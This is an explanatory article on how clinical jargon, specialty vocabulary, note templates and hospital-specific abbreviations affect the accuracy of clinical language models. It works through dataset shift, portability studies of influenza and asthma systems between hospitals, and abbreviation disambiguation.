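# How jargon, specialty vocabulary and documentation style change the accuracy of clinical language models

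## How clinical notes differ, and how that can change a model's accuracy

Clinical notes are the free text that doctors, nurses, therapists and other staff write about patients, such as admission notes, daily progress notes, radiology reports, discharge summaries and letters between doctors. Hospitals keep them in electronic health record (EHR) software, which also holds orders and results. A clinical language model is any system that reads or writes such text. It can be a set of hand-written rules, a model trained on notes, or a general large language model (LLM) that follows written instructions. Hospitals and researchers use these systems to find patients with a given disease, assign diagnosis codes, extract drugs and findings, and summarise long records.

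Clinical staff write notes in shorthand that varies with specialty, profession, hospital, country, writer and year. A clinical language model's measured accuracy therefore depends on the notes its developers tested it on, and can differ on other notes.

### One line of shorthand

Here is an invented but ordinary line from an emergency department: "62M c/o SOB 3/7, PMH MI, NKDA". A reader has to supply the following.

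- "62M" is a man aged 62. Nothing marks the number as an age except its place at the start of the line.
- "c/o" is "complaining of", so what follows is the patient's own report and not yet a finding.
- "SOB" is shortness of breath, as Open Education Alberta's *abbreviation review* has it.
- "3/7" is "for three days". In Radiopaedia's *medical abbreviations and acronyms miscellaneous* a number over 7 counts days, over 52 weeks and over 12 months. Without that convention it looks like a date or a fraction.
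- "PMH" is past medical history, according to ASHA's *common medical abbreviations*, a list from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association. It puts whatever comes next in the past.
- "MI" is myocardial infarction, a heart attack. Because of the "PMH" before it, this man is not known to be having one now.
- "NKDA" is "nil known drug allergies", as Rowcroft Hospice's *Prescribing abbreviations* spells it out. The negation sits inside the abbreviation, where a program that searches for "no" or "not" will miss it.

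The UK's National Health Service publishes a list of abbreviations for patients, *understanding abbreviations*, which doesn't include SOB, PMH, MI or NKDA. The page opens with a warning that staff sometimes use one abbreviation for different things. *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system* cites a study in which patients' comprehension of ten common abbreviations rose from 62% to 95% when the words were written out. It also cites a study in which general practitioners routinely misread six common abbreviations in discharge summaries from their local hospital.

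Clinicians can write brief notes to each other because the reader understands the situation. *Linguistic and ontological challenges of multiple domains contributing to transformed health ecosystems* (Kreuzthaler, Brochhausen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "MCP, pale, cld, 90/45, 130/min", which tells an emergency clinician that a minimally conscious patient is in life-threatening shock. The clinician already expects a blood pressure and a pulse, so the values are enough, and would understand the line even if they were mistyped as "90/455" and "130/s". Kreuzthaler and colleagues argue that an automated decision support system would not tolerate a missing parameter. This applies to software with a fixed field for each value. A current LLM would probably understand the line despite the typing errors, but it would still have to work out the meaning of "MCP", which can also stand for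 monocalcium phosphate or metacarpophalangeal.

### Notes are not journal articles

Most freely downloadable medical text is published text, and developers have often trained on it because privacy law restricts access to real clinical notes. Journal editors make authors define their acronyms and write complete sentences, but clinical language is closer to WhatsApp messages and tweets, according to Kreuzthaler and colleagues. *Extracting information from the text of electronic medical records* distinguishes discharge summaries, test reports and letters, which may be in standard English, from consultation notes, where grammatical subjects are very rare and even finite verbs are uncommon. Clinical text also contains uncorrected errors, such as "no evidence of evidence of fracture", which *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) quotes from a radiology report.

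In *Characteristics of Finnish and Swedish intensive care nursing narratives*, Allvin, Carlsson and colleagues (2011) studied nurses' daily notes from one intensive care unit in each country. Almost no sentence had a subject, and about half had no verb. The missing subject was usually the patient or the clinician, so human readers lost little information. But a general Finnish grammar analyser failed to recognise 36% of the Finnish text, punctuation included, and became substantially more useful only after its developers added about 3,500 common intensive-care terms.

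### Where the variation comes from

Linguists call the restricted vocabulary and grammar of a working group a sublanguage, an idea that goes back to Zellig Harris. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) cites his 1991 book and a 2002 paper in which Friedman and colleagues used his theories to describe two biomedical sublanguages. Medicine is a sublanguage that contains smaller ones. *Clinical Document Corpora* (Hahn, 2024), a survey of German medical text collections, notes that oncology, cardiology and radiology differ in terminology and reporting standards, and that within each specialty, discharge summaries, pathology reports and nursing notes also differ. Germany's standard list of clinical document classes has more than 400 entries.

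Types of clinical notes differ in both length and sentence style. In 138,250 notes from Mount Sinai Hospital, *Exploring Named Entity Recognition Potential* found an average of about 24 sentences in a pathology note, 17 in a progress note and fewer than 5 in a radiology note. *Design considerations for a hierarchical semantic compositional framework* describes formal, complete sentences in radiology reports, fragments in primary care notes, and long episodic sentences in discharge summaries.

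The writer's profession changes both the subject and the style of a clinical note. Taylor, Schofield and colleagues (2024) point out in *Developing Healthcare Language Model Embedding Spaces* that a social worker writes about the patient's circumstances, an occupational therapist about everyday functioning, and a physician about examinations and treatment plans. Notes also vary with the writer's rank. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) examined progress notes from one US medical intensive care unit with a single record system. Notes by residents (doctors in specialist training) had a median length of 10,690 characters, with half of the text copied from elsewhere in the record. Notes by the attending physicians who supervise them had a median length of 1,922 characters, with 17% of the text copied.

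Hospitals also add words of their own. In *Automatic inference of ICD-10 codes from German ophthalmologic physicians’ letters*, Böhringer, Angelova and colleagues (2024) built a system on one eye hospital's letters and tested it at three. According to Hahn, the system coded common eye disorders mostly accurately, but its accuracy varied considerably for others, particularly rare diseases. The hospitals also used abbreviations that made sense only in-house, which Hahn calls local "dialects".

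Differences in templates and headings are easier to overlook, because human readers see them as layout. The Swedish nurses in Allvin and colleagues' study had to choose headings from a fixed list, and filed body temperature under "circulation" and level of sedation under "sleep". The Finnish nurses wrote their own headings or none, so the same content could appear under "haemodynamics", "blood pressure" or "pulse". A program that looked for sedation under a heading about consciousness would miss it in the Swedish notes, even if it recognised all the vocabulary. Structure also varies within one country, even in a single section of one type of document. *Diagnosis decoded* (Frings, Rust and colleagues, 2025) examined the diagnosis section of 436 discharge summaries from 112 German institutions and needed 87 categories to describe its structure and content. About half of the sections (51.8%)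 listed only the diagnoses, 37.2% added a brief course of the illness, and 11.0% went into detail.

Spelling ("oesophagus", "esophagus") and everyday terms vary by country. Taylor and colleagues give "A&E" as a British name for what US notes call the "ED", though the NHS list has both. They also cite "#" for a broken bone and "bds" for twice a day as examples of unintuitive clinical shorthand.

Individual writers also have their own habits. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* reports an audit of 200 Australian discharge letters, most of them by doctors in their first two years, which found 350 different abbreviations, 49% of which occurred exactly once. Allvin and colleagues found about 350 variants of the word "Noradrenalin" in the Finnish notes and about 60 in the Swedish. Finnish adds many endings to its nouns, so part of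 the Finnish figure may be grammar, but the variants in either language would be hard to cover with a list of exact spellings.

Notes also change over time. Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, studied nearly three million notes from 46 specialties at one academic centre. The median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018, and the share of text identical to the patient's previous note rose from 47.9% to 58.8%. In the intensive care unit that Grattan and colleagues studied, the share of text in residents' notes that was newly typed or dictated fell from 18% in 2017 to 9% in 2022. Ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, now add text that no clinician composed.

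Moving a model from one hospital to another usually changes several of these things at once, so it is hard to tell which one lowered its accuracy.

### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a set of notes contains 100 findings that a system should detect. The system detects 71 of them and raises 24 false alarms. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true findings that the system detects, here 71/100, or 0.71. Precision is the share of its detections that are right, here 71/(71 + 24), or 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73.

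Unfamiliar wording tends to lower recall because the system misses terms it cannot match. Precision tends to fall when a familiar term has an unfamiliar meaning, because the system reports something that is not there. F1 combines recall and precision, so readers cannot tell from F1 alone which one fell. Precision also depends on how common the finding is. If other notes contain only 50 true findings, the same recall and the same 24 false alarms give a precision of about 0.60, even if the language is unchanged.

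Some models give each patient or note a score instead of a yes or no. The usual measure for these models is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC ignores the threshold at which a hospital acts. If new wording lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but at the old threshold the system misses cases it used to catch.

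### What each kind of model depends on

A rule-based system matches only the exact strings listed in its rules. A rule for heart attacks might list "myocardial infarction", "heart attack" and "MI", and discard a match when "no" or "denies" comes just before it. *Automatically Detecting Failures in Natural Language Processing Tools for Online Community Text* reports that misspellings such as "byopsi" in patients' online posts caused false negatives. Clinical notes should have fewer of these errors, because clinicians misspell medical words less often than patients do. When a string is missing from the list, an engineer can usually see which one and add it.

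A trained model depends on word patterns in the notes it learned from. Developers give it examples with the right answers marked, and training adjusts its internal weights until its output fits them. If they start from an existing model, this is called fine-tuning. Such a model can handle a phrase that nobody listed if it resembles something in the training notes, but it can find plain English harder than jargon. *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026) tested a system that marks clinical decisions in text. Its exact-match recall fell as the wording became more like ordinary prose, with more pronouns and stopwords (function words such as "the" and "of"). It handled clipped statements about drugs and diagnoses better than advice to patients. The link with stopwords held after the analysis controlled for the type of decision. The paper suggests that the training text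 contained many clipped passages and few in an advisory style. Exact-match recall counts a decision only when the system marks its precise boundaries, so some of the loss may come from misplaced boundaries in longer sentences.

An LLM used with instructions alone depends on how much text similar to the note was in its pretraining data. That data probably includes common US shorthand but not an abbreviation used on only one ward, whose meaning the model then has to infer from the surrounding words. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no publicly available model existed for "NHS language" and that most clinical models used US data.

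The three kinds overlap, since a hospital can fine-tune an LLM or put rules around one. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* compared several combinations on three tasks and found that small models pretrained on clinical notes and then fine-tuned beat GPT-3 working from a prompt. GPT-3 is several generations old, so that ranking is out of date. A less dated result comes from the paper's narrower comparison of two versions of the same model design, T5-Base, one pretrained on general text and the other pretrained from scratch on clinical notes. On labelling follow-up instructions in discharge summaries, the clinical version had an F1 score, averaged over types of instruction, of 0.652, compared with 0.594 for the general version. On questions about radiology reports, the clinical version's F1 was 0.710, compared with 0.662.

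However, the pretraining notes and the test tasks all came from MIMIC, a research database of records from one Boston hospital. The gain therefore combines the effects of familiarity with clinical language in general and with that hospital's way of writing, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

### Two forms of dataset shift

Dataset shift is a difference between the data on which developers built or tested a model and the data it meets in use. Let x be the text of a note and y the correct answer, for instance whether the patient is short of breath. The joint probability of text and answer splits into two factors:

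p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

In this section, p(x) is how often each wording occurs, and p(y | x) is how likely each answer is given that wording. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* describes the standard distinction between covariate shift, where p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays stable, and concept shift, where p(y | x) changes.

Covariate shift occurs when notes use different wording for the same meaning. Suppose two hospitals treat the same kinds of patient, but at one, 80% of notes on breathless patients use "SOB" and 20% use "dyspnoea", while at the other the shares are reversed. A system that catches 95% of the "SOB" notes and 50% of the "dyspnoea" notes has a recall of 0.86 at the first hospital (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50) and 0.59 at the second. A system equally good at both words would have the same recall at both hospitals. This agrees with the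 general result in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that, with enough training data, a model flexible enough to capture the true relationship still predicts optimally under covariate shift, whereas an over-constrained one may fit well only in some regions of the data. One remedy the paper describes is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the target data.

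Concept shift occurs when a familiar string has a new meaning. In everyday Polish "por." stands for "compare", but *Terminology extraction from medical texts in Polish* notes that in the discharge documents of a children's hospital it more often stands for "clinic". More training on everyday Polish would only reinforce a model's wrong reading, so it should be trained on hospital examples labeled with the correct meanings.

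Whether a difference between texts counts as concept shift, where p(y | x) changes, or only as a change in p(x) depends on what x is. If x is a bare abbreviation, there is concept shift when its meaning differs between a newspaper and a discharge summary. But when x is the whole document, the neighbouring words may settle the meaning, leaving only unfamiliar contexts. This is one reason to expect models that read long passages to do better than word lists. Both kinds of change can also happen together. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* recommends dropping the requirement that p(y | x) stay fixed when p(x) changes, because an unmeasured factor can affect both the inputs and their relation to the outcome.

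Neither form has to involve language. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the example of COVID-19, which disrupted models of hospital occupancy because admissions shifted drastically towards higher-risk patients. A model's lower score at a new hospital may be due to sicker patients as much as to unfamiliar notes.

### London and US notes as a test of p(x)

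Training a model to predict the next word in one collection of notes and then testing it on another can show whether the two differ, without the need to choose a clinical task. Searle, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021) did this in *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text*, while studying how repetitive notes are. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on US intensive-care notes from MIMIC-III and, separately, on about 26,000 documents from the records of stroke patients at King's College Hospital in London. They measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits of surprise per token (a word or piece of a word). A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

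| Notes used for training | Perplexity on unseen notes from the same collection | Perplexity on the other country's notes |
|---|---|---|
| US intensive care, all diagnoses | 3.15 | 94.19 |
| US intensive care, stroke only | 5.38 | 119.66 |
| London, stroke | 9.58 | 23.98 (all diagnoses), 23.05 (stroke only) |

GPT-2 without any clinical training had a perplexity of 35.56 on Wikipedia articles (lower is better). After training on US notes, it had a far higher perplexity on London notes. The London model did about equally well on US stroke notes and on US notes of every kind, so a shared diagnosis gave almost no help.

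Searle and colleagues attribute the lopsided result to the variety of the London records, which include outpatient notes, patient letters and procedure reports, while MIMIC-III has only inpatient intensive-care notes. That explanation seems right but incomplete, and it means the results do not isolate a British-American difference, because country, hospital, care setting and document type all changed together. Over-specialisation may also have played a part, since the model trained on all the US notes became much worse on Wikipedia text (204.9, against 74.51 for the London model). The experiment had no labels (y), so it shows that the text distribution, p(x), differed greatly between the two collections, but not how many diagnoses a working system would have missed.

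### Changed notes, another site or a changed model

Performance drift is a change in an unchanged model's accuracy caused by a change in the text it processes. It can happen over time, when a hospital adopts a new template or record system, or when the model is moved to a site where staff already write differently. A model therefore needs checking before it is used at a new site and repeatedly afterwards, since a model that passed last year may fail this year.

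A change in the model is different from a change in the notes, even when both appear to have the same effect on the score. A supplier may replace the LLM behind a product, or a hospital may edit the model's instructions or fine-tune it again. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* mentions that a model will likely need to be fine-tuned again regularly where a hospital changes how its staff write notes, and after that both the model and the notes have changed.

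Evaluators can separate the effect of changes in the notes from the effect of a model update by varying one at a time. Running the same version of the model on old and new notes shows the effect of changes in the text, along with any change in the patients. Running the old and new versions on the same notes shows the effect of the update. Comparisons between hospitals also need to account for when the notes were written. The MIMIC-III notes date from 2001 to 2012, so a model trained on them and tested on another hospital's recent notes faces a decade or more of changes in documentation habits as well as differences between the two hospitals.

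## Rule-based systems moved between hospitals: influenza and asthma

The systems in this section predate large language models, and a hospital would probably not build them this way today. They are still useful to study because, when one misses a finding at a new hospital, someone can look up which rule should have caught it and why that rule failed, which is often impossible with a trained model.

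### Two influenza parsers

Public health agencies want to spot outbreaks without waiting for clinicians to report cases. One way is to run emergency department notes through a parser, a program that turns free text into a coded list of symptoms and signs. *The effects of natural language processing on cross-institutional portability of influenza case* (Ferraro, Ye and colleagues, 2017) examined how well a parser built in one health system worked in another, using Intermountain Healthcare in Utah and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) in Pennsylvania.

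A separate team built a parser for each of the two health systems. Both teams wrote rules for Topaz, a tool that searches for text patterns and then chains rules together to determine whether a finding is present or absent, whether it is recent or old, and whether it concerns the patient or a relative. Each team had 200 notes from its own health system, 80 of them with the findings already marked. The teams could not communicate or see each other's notes. Once a team thought it could not improve its parser any further, the parser ran once on 200 new notes from each system.

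All the test notes came from patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza. Nurses had marked 70 relevant findings in them as present or absent, and they agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Ferraro and colleagues also compared the words the nurses had marked for each finding. Word frequencies differed significantly between the two health systems for 49 of the 70 findings. Their example is chest wall retractions, where the flesh around the ribs pulls inwards as a patient struggles to breathe. Clinicians at one hospital might write that the patient "was using his accessory muscles for respiration", while those at another might describe abdominal breathing with subcostal and suprasternal retractions.

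| Test notes | Parser | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | Utah | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Utah | Pittsburgh | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Pittsburgh | Pittsburgh | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Pittsburgh | Utah | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The Utah parser's recall fell from 0.71 at home to 0.53 in Pittsburgh, while the Pittsburgh parser's fell from 0.73 to 0.67 in Utah. These drops depend on the difficulty of the notes as well as the quality of the parser, so comparing both parsers on the same notes is cleaner. In Pittsburgh, the Utah parser caught 53 of every 100 findings and the local parser caught 73. In Utah, the Pittsburgh parser caught 67 and the local parser caught 71, but the Pittsburgh parser was more precise, so their F1 scores were equal.

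### Section headings and narrow rules

The Utah developer had used section headings to interpret the text beneath them. A mention of pneumonia under "Family history", for instance, probably concerns a relative. The rules covered about 150 variants of the headings in Utah notes.

The Utah parser could not identify any of the 15 types of heading in the Pittsburgh notes, so it ignored large segments of clinically relevant text. Heading rules rely on capital letters, closing punctuation, line breaks and section order as well as on words, so a parser can miss a heading that means the same as one it recognizes. The Pittsburgh parser did not look for sections and processed the whole note at both sites.

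The Utah parser's precision in Pittsburgh was still 0.80, the same as the local parser's. Skipped text would explain this, because a parser can't produce false positives from text it never processes. The Utah parser's recall was lower than the local parser's, both for findings recorded in the notes as present (0.47 against 0.68) and for those recorded as absent (0.58 against 0.77).

The Utah rules were also narrower because they included words around the clinical term, while many of the Pittsburgh rules looked for a simple term. For example, a hypothetical rule that looks for "cough" will match "pt w/ cough 3d", but one that requires "complains of cough" will not. The narrower rule also depends on the clinician's phrasing, so it has more ways to fail at a hospital where clinicians write differently.

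Developers usually accept narrower rules because they expect fewer false alarms. Here the benefit was small even in Utah, where the local parser's overall precision was lower than the Pittsburgh parser's. Its precision was slightly higher for findings recorded as present (0.74 against 0.70) but much lower for those recorded as absent (0.75 against 0.87).

Ferraro and colleagues do not report running the Utah parser with its heading rules switched off, although Topaz allows this, so their results don't show how much of the 20-point gap in recall came from headings and how much from narrow rules. The headings were probably the larger cause, since an unrecognised heading can make the parser miss a whole section, while a narrow rule misses one finding at a time.

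The patients may have differed too. The 70 findings occurred with different frequencies in the two sets of notes, which Ferraro and colleagues attributed to either what clinicians chose to record or how patients presented. The Utah test notes for children under six covered about a month in early 2007, while the Pittsburgh ones ran from October 2009 to February 2011, which included part of the H1N1 pandemic. These differences complicate any comparison between sites, but not a comparison of two parsers on the same notes.

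An LLM that receives the whole note can use the text below a heading without recognising the heading. The same failure could still occur if another program selects sections and passes only those to the LLM.

### From missed findings to missed influenza

Public health agencies care more about influenza cases than individual findings, so Ferraro and colleagues passed each parser's output to a Bayesian network, a statistical model that calculates the probability of a diagnosis from whichever findings are available. The network sorted emergency visits into influenza (a positive laboratory test), influenza-like illness from another cause (negative tests only) and everything else.

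The researchers trained a separate network for each combination of notes and parser, using 47,504 visits in Utah and 41,189 in Pittsburgh. They then tested the networks on a year of emergency visits, 182,386 in Utah and 238,722 in Pittsburgh. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

| Test visits | Parser | Influenza against all other visits | Influenza against influenza-like illness |
|---|---|---|---|
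| Utah | Utah | 0.932 | 0.698 |
| Utah | Pittsburgh | 0.936 | 0.748 |
| Pittsburgh | Pittsburgh | 0.954 | 0.766 |
| Pittsburgh | Utah | 0.843 | 0.654 |

In Pittsburgh, switching from the local parser to the Utah one lowered the AUROC for influenza from 0.954 to 0.843. This means the probability that a random influenza case ranked below a random other visit rose from about 5% to about 16%. Accuracy fell even though the network was trained on Pittsburgh visits coded by the Utah parser, and so could adjust to that parser's omissions. A hospital that imported both the parser and a network trained in Utah might do even worse.

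On Utah visits, the Pittsburgh parser supported influenza detection as well as the local parser did, and it was better at separating influenza from similar illnesses. Ferraro and colleagues suggest that precision may matter more than recall when two illnesses look alike. This after-the-fact explanation is plausible, but the Pittsburgh results show that recall also matters for this task. On Pittsburgh visits, the two parsers had equal precision, but the one with lower recall did much worse at separating influenza from similar illnesses (0.654 against 0.766). Alternatively, the parsers may have caught different findings, only some of which help identify influenza.

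Recall on findings was therefore an unreliable guide to the whole system's performance. A four-point difference in recall did not visibly harm performance in Utah, but a 20-point difference in Pittsburgh harmed it a lot. Ferraro and colleagues consider the results with imported parsers reasonable where an agency needs surveillance quickly and widely. They are judging whether the system can help follow an outbreak, and a hospital that wanted to use the same output for individual patients would need a stricter standard.

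### An asthma system moved from Mayo Clinic to Sanford

In the influenza study, each parser ran unchanged in the other health system. Sohn, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical documentation variations and NLP system portability*, also measured how well a system performed after local adjustment. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the handling of ordinary text by software.) Their system, built at Mayo Clinic, checks a child's record against a fixed set of criteria for asthma. They applied it at Sanford Children's Hospital, which used a different EHR system, and studied 298 children from each institution.

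The F1 score was 0.937 at Mayo. At Sanford it was 0.813 before refinement and 0.908 after, so refinement recovered about three quarters of the drop.

A score after refinement can be too high if engineers measure it on the same records they used to make the adjustments. A companion paper, *Natural Language Processing for Asthma Ascertainment in Different Practice Settings* (2018), addresses this problem by dividing 595 Sanford children into 298 for adapting the system and 297 for a blind test. In the blind test, a human reviewer identified 72 children with asthma. The adapted system found 66 of them, missed six and wrongly flagged eight others, which gives an F1 of about 0.90. The adjustments evidently worked for other children at the same hospital, but this result doesn't show how well the adapted system would work at a third hospital.

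Later use of the system has not settled that question. *Application of a natural language processing algorithm to early asthma ascertainment*, a study of adults, drew its patients from a single Minnesota county and lists this as a limitation.

### Does similar meaning predict portability?

Sohn and colleagues also measured how similar the two sets of records were. Similarity was 0.669 for words, 0.944 for topics and 0.971 for asthma-related concepts. The institutions differed in which types of note contained most of the asthma-related concepts.

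A common way to calculate such scores is cosine similarity. For each hospital, the researcher lists how often each term occurs. If the two lists of counts are a and b, the similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching counts and adds the products, and the bottom line adjusts for the size of each list. For counts, the result runs from 0 (no terms in common) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions).

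Suppose one hospital writes "SOB" 80 times, "dyspnoea" 20 times and "cough" 50 times, while another writes "SOB" 20 times, "dyspnoea" 80 times and "cough" 50 times. The cosine similarity of their word counts is 5,700/9,300, or 0.61. If "SOB" and "dyspnoea" are counted as one concept, breathlessness, both hospitals mention it 100 times and cough 50 times, so the similarity is 1.

Sohn and colleagues argue that similarity of meaning is important for estimating portability, because the asthma criteria depend largely on asthma-related concepts. This makes sense because an engineer can add the missing words when two hospitals record the same concepts in different words, but new synonyms can't recover a concept that one hospital never records.

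The evidence for the claim is thin because it comes from one pair of institutions, which gives only one outcome to compare with all the similarity scores. To show that concept similarity predicts portability better than word similarity, researchers would need to compare how closely each score tracks the loss in accuracy across many pairs of sites. Concept scores also tend to be higher because grouping synonyms removes differences, as in the example above, so the gap between 0.971 and 0.669 is weak evidence by itself.

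In the first Sanford result, F1 fell by 0.124 before anyone adjusted the system, even though concept similarity was nearly perfect. This counts against a strong version of the claim. High similarity of meaning may show that a system can be adjusted to work at a new site, but it did not ensure good performance at Sanford before adjustment.

A similarity score of this kind is the same whether a system moves from Utah to Pittsburgh or from Pittsburgh to Utah. In the influenza study, however, one parser lost 18 points of recall when it was moved and the other lost six. No single score for the two sets of notes could have predicted both results, because much of the difference came from how the teams had written their rules. Predicting portability requires identifying what the system depends on, such as headings or exact phrases, and checking whether the new notes contain it.

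*Quality assessment of functional status documentation in EHRs across different healthcare institutions* defines portability as reaching "similar enough" results after proper refinement. By that definition, the Sanford result to judge is 0.908, the score after refinement, but a hospital that installs the system without changing it gets 0.813. The same paper examined how institutions record patients' ability to manage activities of daily living. Two relied heavily on standard assessment instruments, and a third did not use them in its notes at all. Rules written around a particular instrument would have nothing to match at the third institution, even if its staff recorded the same abilities in ordinary sentences.

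Ferraro and colleagues suggest mapping each hospital's words to a shared dictionary of concepts as a possible remedy, but they also point to its limits. In earlier work at Intermountain, a standard medical lexicon covered only 48.7% of the vocabulary in the ten most common types of note.

### The work of adaptation

F1 scores before and after adjustment do not measure how much work the adjustment took. Carrell, Schoen and colleagues (2017) adapted an existing system for measuring the quality of colonoscopies to reports from four settings, which differed in location, type of practice, method of paying doctors, and EHR. They succeeded, but it took considerably more time and effort than they had expected. In *Adapting clinical NLP methods for multi-site medical products research*, a presentation at the US Food and Drug Administration, Carrell (2017) put the time at more than two years.

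The job was not quick, even though three of the four settings used the same record software, Epic. Each site had to assemble two years of colonoscopy reports and the related pathology reports, remove patients' identities and sign data agreements. Engineers at the lead site then adapted the language-processing software. Matching the reports also took work because the records did not link each pathology report to its colonoscopy. In one dataset, 92% of the pathology reports had the same date as the procedure, and the rest were dated up to two weeks before or after it.

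Carrell gives an example from another project of how layout can change meaning. A clinician's note had "COPD oxygen and steroid dependent" on one line, and the next line began "on oxycontin and oxycodone for dyspnea and pain". (COPD is chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.) The database behind the record system had dropped the line break, so a program searching for opioid addiction found "dependent on oxycontin" and flagged the patient. A clinician looking at the original screen would not have made this mistake.

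Long lists of synonyms add to the work. For infection with the bacterium *Clostridium difficile*, Carrell found that one term covered 63% of mentions and six more covered another 32%, but the last 5% required 23 additional terms. An engineer can cover most mentions quickly and then spend a long time on the rest, which may be worded differently at the next hospital.

Rule-based systems move between hospitals more easily for some tasks. *Accurate identification of colonoscopy quality and polyp findings using natural language processing* (2017) reports accuracy between 95% and 100% on diverse types of colonoscopy report, for items such as whether the bowel was clean enough to examine. Sensitivity for large polyps was 90.5%, but this estimate was less certain, with a confidence interval from 69.6% to 98.8%. These are narrow questions about one kind of procedure report. Carrell considers simpler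 tasks the best candidates for use at several sites.

Even a simple task can need several attempts. Carrell describes a program that extracted the degree of arterial narrowing from imaging reports at seven sites in eMERGE, a US research network that combines genetic data with health records. Although its developers designed it to be portable, they had to add a check on the type of examination, and then a rule to ignore standard text about normal ranges, which a program could mistake for the patient's result.

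*Evaluation of the portability of computable phenotypes with natural language processing* (Pacheco, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger eMERGE project with nine sites. The network added text processing to six of its existing algorithms for finding patients with particular conditions. A lead site developed each new version, and at least one other site checked it against patients' charts. For lupus, recall rose from 79% to 91%, while precision fell from 99% to 96%. For patients with both asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, recall rose from 38% to 54% overall, but the algorithm did worse at the second site.

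In Pacheco and colleagues' table, precision for familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited cholesterol disorder, fell from 96–98% to 74–96%. They nonetheless write that precision and recall held steady or improved for every algorithm except the one for lupus.

Each algorithm took six months or more to develop and validate, but other sites then needed only weeks to install it. The algorithm for electrocardiogram reports took 11 months to develop and validate, and one to three weeks to install. The sites estimated these elapsed times afterwards, partly from memory. The comparison also understates the time needed to move a system, because the development time includes chart review and the installation time does not. A hospital that wanted to know how accurate the algorithm was on its own patients would have to review charts as well.

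Many of the problems that Pacheco and colleagues list had little to do with medical vocabulary:

- An algorithm might call for "radiology notes", but sites had no common category of that name and had to match their own document types to it by hand.
- A colon ended an item at some sites and opened a list at others.
- Some notes included general educational material for patients, which lowered accuracy.
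- At one site many dermatology records were on paper, so the algorithm for atopic dermatitis missed many cases.
- The software for detecting negation counted "atrial fibrillation/flutter is no longer present" as a current case.

A modern LLM would probably handle the last example and perhaps the colons. But it could not recover a paper record that nobody had converted to text, or a note that the site filed under a type the program did not search.

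Under eMERGE's usual procedure, a second site began checking an algorithm only after the lead site had finished and validated it. Pacheco and colleagues recommend that both sites review charts at the start, while the lead site is still writing the algorithm. Each site would review perhaps 100 to 200 patients, including at least 50 confirmed cases. Developers can then test every revision on both sets without a new round of chart review. A team in Utah working this way could have tested its heading rules on Pittsburgh notes while still writing them.

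## Abbreviations that mean different things in different places

A rule-based system can recognize an ambiguous abbreviation and still assign it a meaning the writer didn't intend. An engineer can fix a missed synonym by adding it to the system's list, but the ambiguous abbreviation is already there. Frings and colleagues found at least one abbreviation in 92% of the German diagnosis sections they examined, and "CA" could stand for carcinoma, coronary artery, cancer antigen or "circa".

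### Detection and expansion

A program that spells out abbreviations has to detect them first and then choose an expansion for each. Detection is hard because many abbreviations are also ordinary words. In *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system* (2022), Rajkomar, Loreaux and colleagues counted 180 of these, including "us" for ultrasound and "it" for iliotibial. A program that treats every "it" the same way will either add errors to the note or miss real abbreviations.

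The choice of expansion depends on the surrounding words. Rajkomar and colleagues give the example of a "pt with chronic lbp who failed pt". The first "pt" is the patient and the second is physical therapy, as a reader can tell from "lbp", low back pain. But the choice also depends on where the note comes from. If the surrounding words depend only on the intended sense, then

P(sense | context, site) ∝ P(context | sense) × P(sense | site)

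where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(context | sense) is how likely those surrounding words are when the writer means a given sense. P(sense | site) is how often writers at that site use the abbreviation in that sense.

In an invented example, "MS" means multiple sclerosis in 90% of uses in a neurology clinic and 10% in a cardiology clinic. Otherwise it means mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The words around one particular "MS" are three times as likely if the writer meant multiple sclerosis as if the writer meant mitral stenosis.

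| Clinic | Odds of multiple sclerosis before reading the context | Odds after | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology | 9 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| Cardiology | 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 | 25% |

A model that keeps the neurology rates will give multiple sclerosis a 96% probability in the cardiology clinic, where the correct figure is 25%. The context there would have to favour multiple sclerosis 9 to 1 for the two senses to be equally likely. If the context never favours either sense by more than 3 to 1, it can't outweigh the model's starting odds, so the model will choose multiple sclerosis every time and be right for 90% of uses in neurology and 10% in cardiology. This is concept shift, because the same words call for a different answer in each clinic.

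The assumption behind the formula will often be slightly wrong, because the strength of the context can differ as well as the odds. A cardiologist may mention multiple sclerosis only in a list of past illnesses, while a neurologist writes a paragraph about it. A site may also use a sense that was absent from the model's training data. If the model gives that sense a probability of zero, the probability will stay at zero whatever the context.

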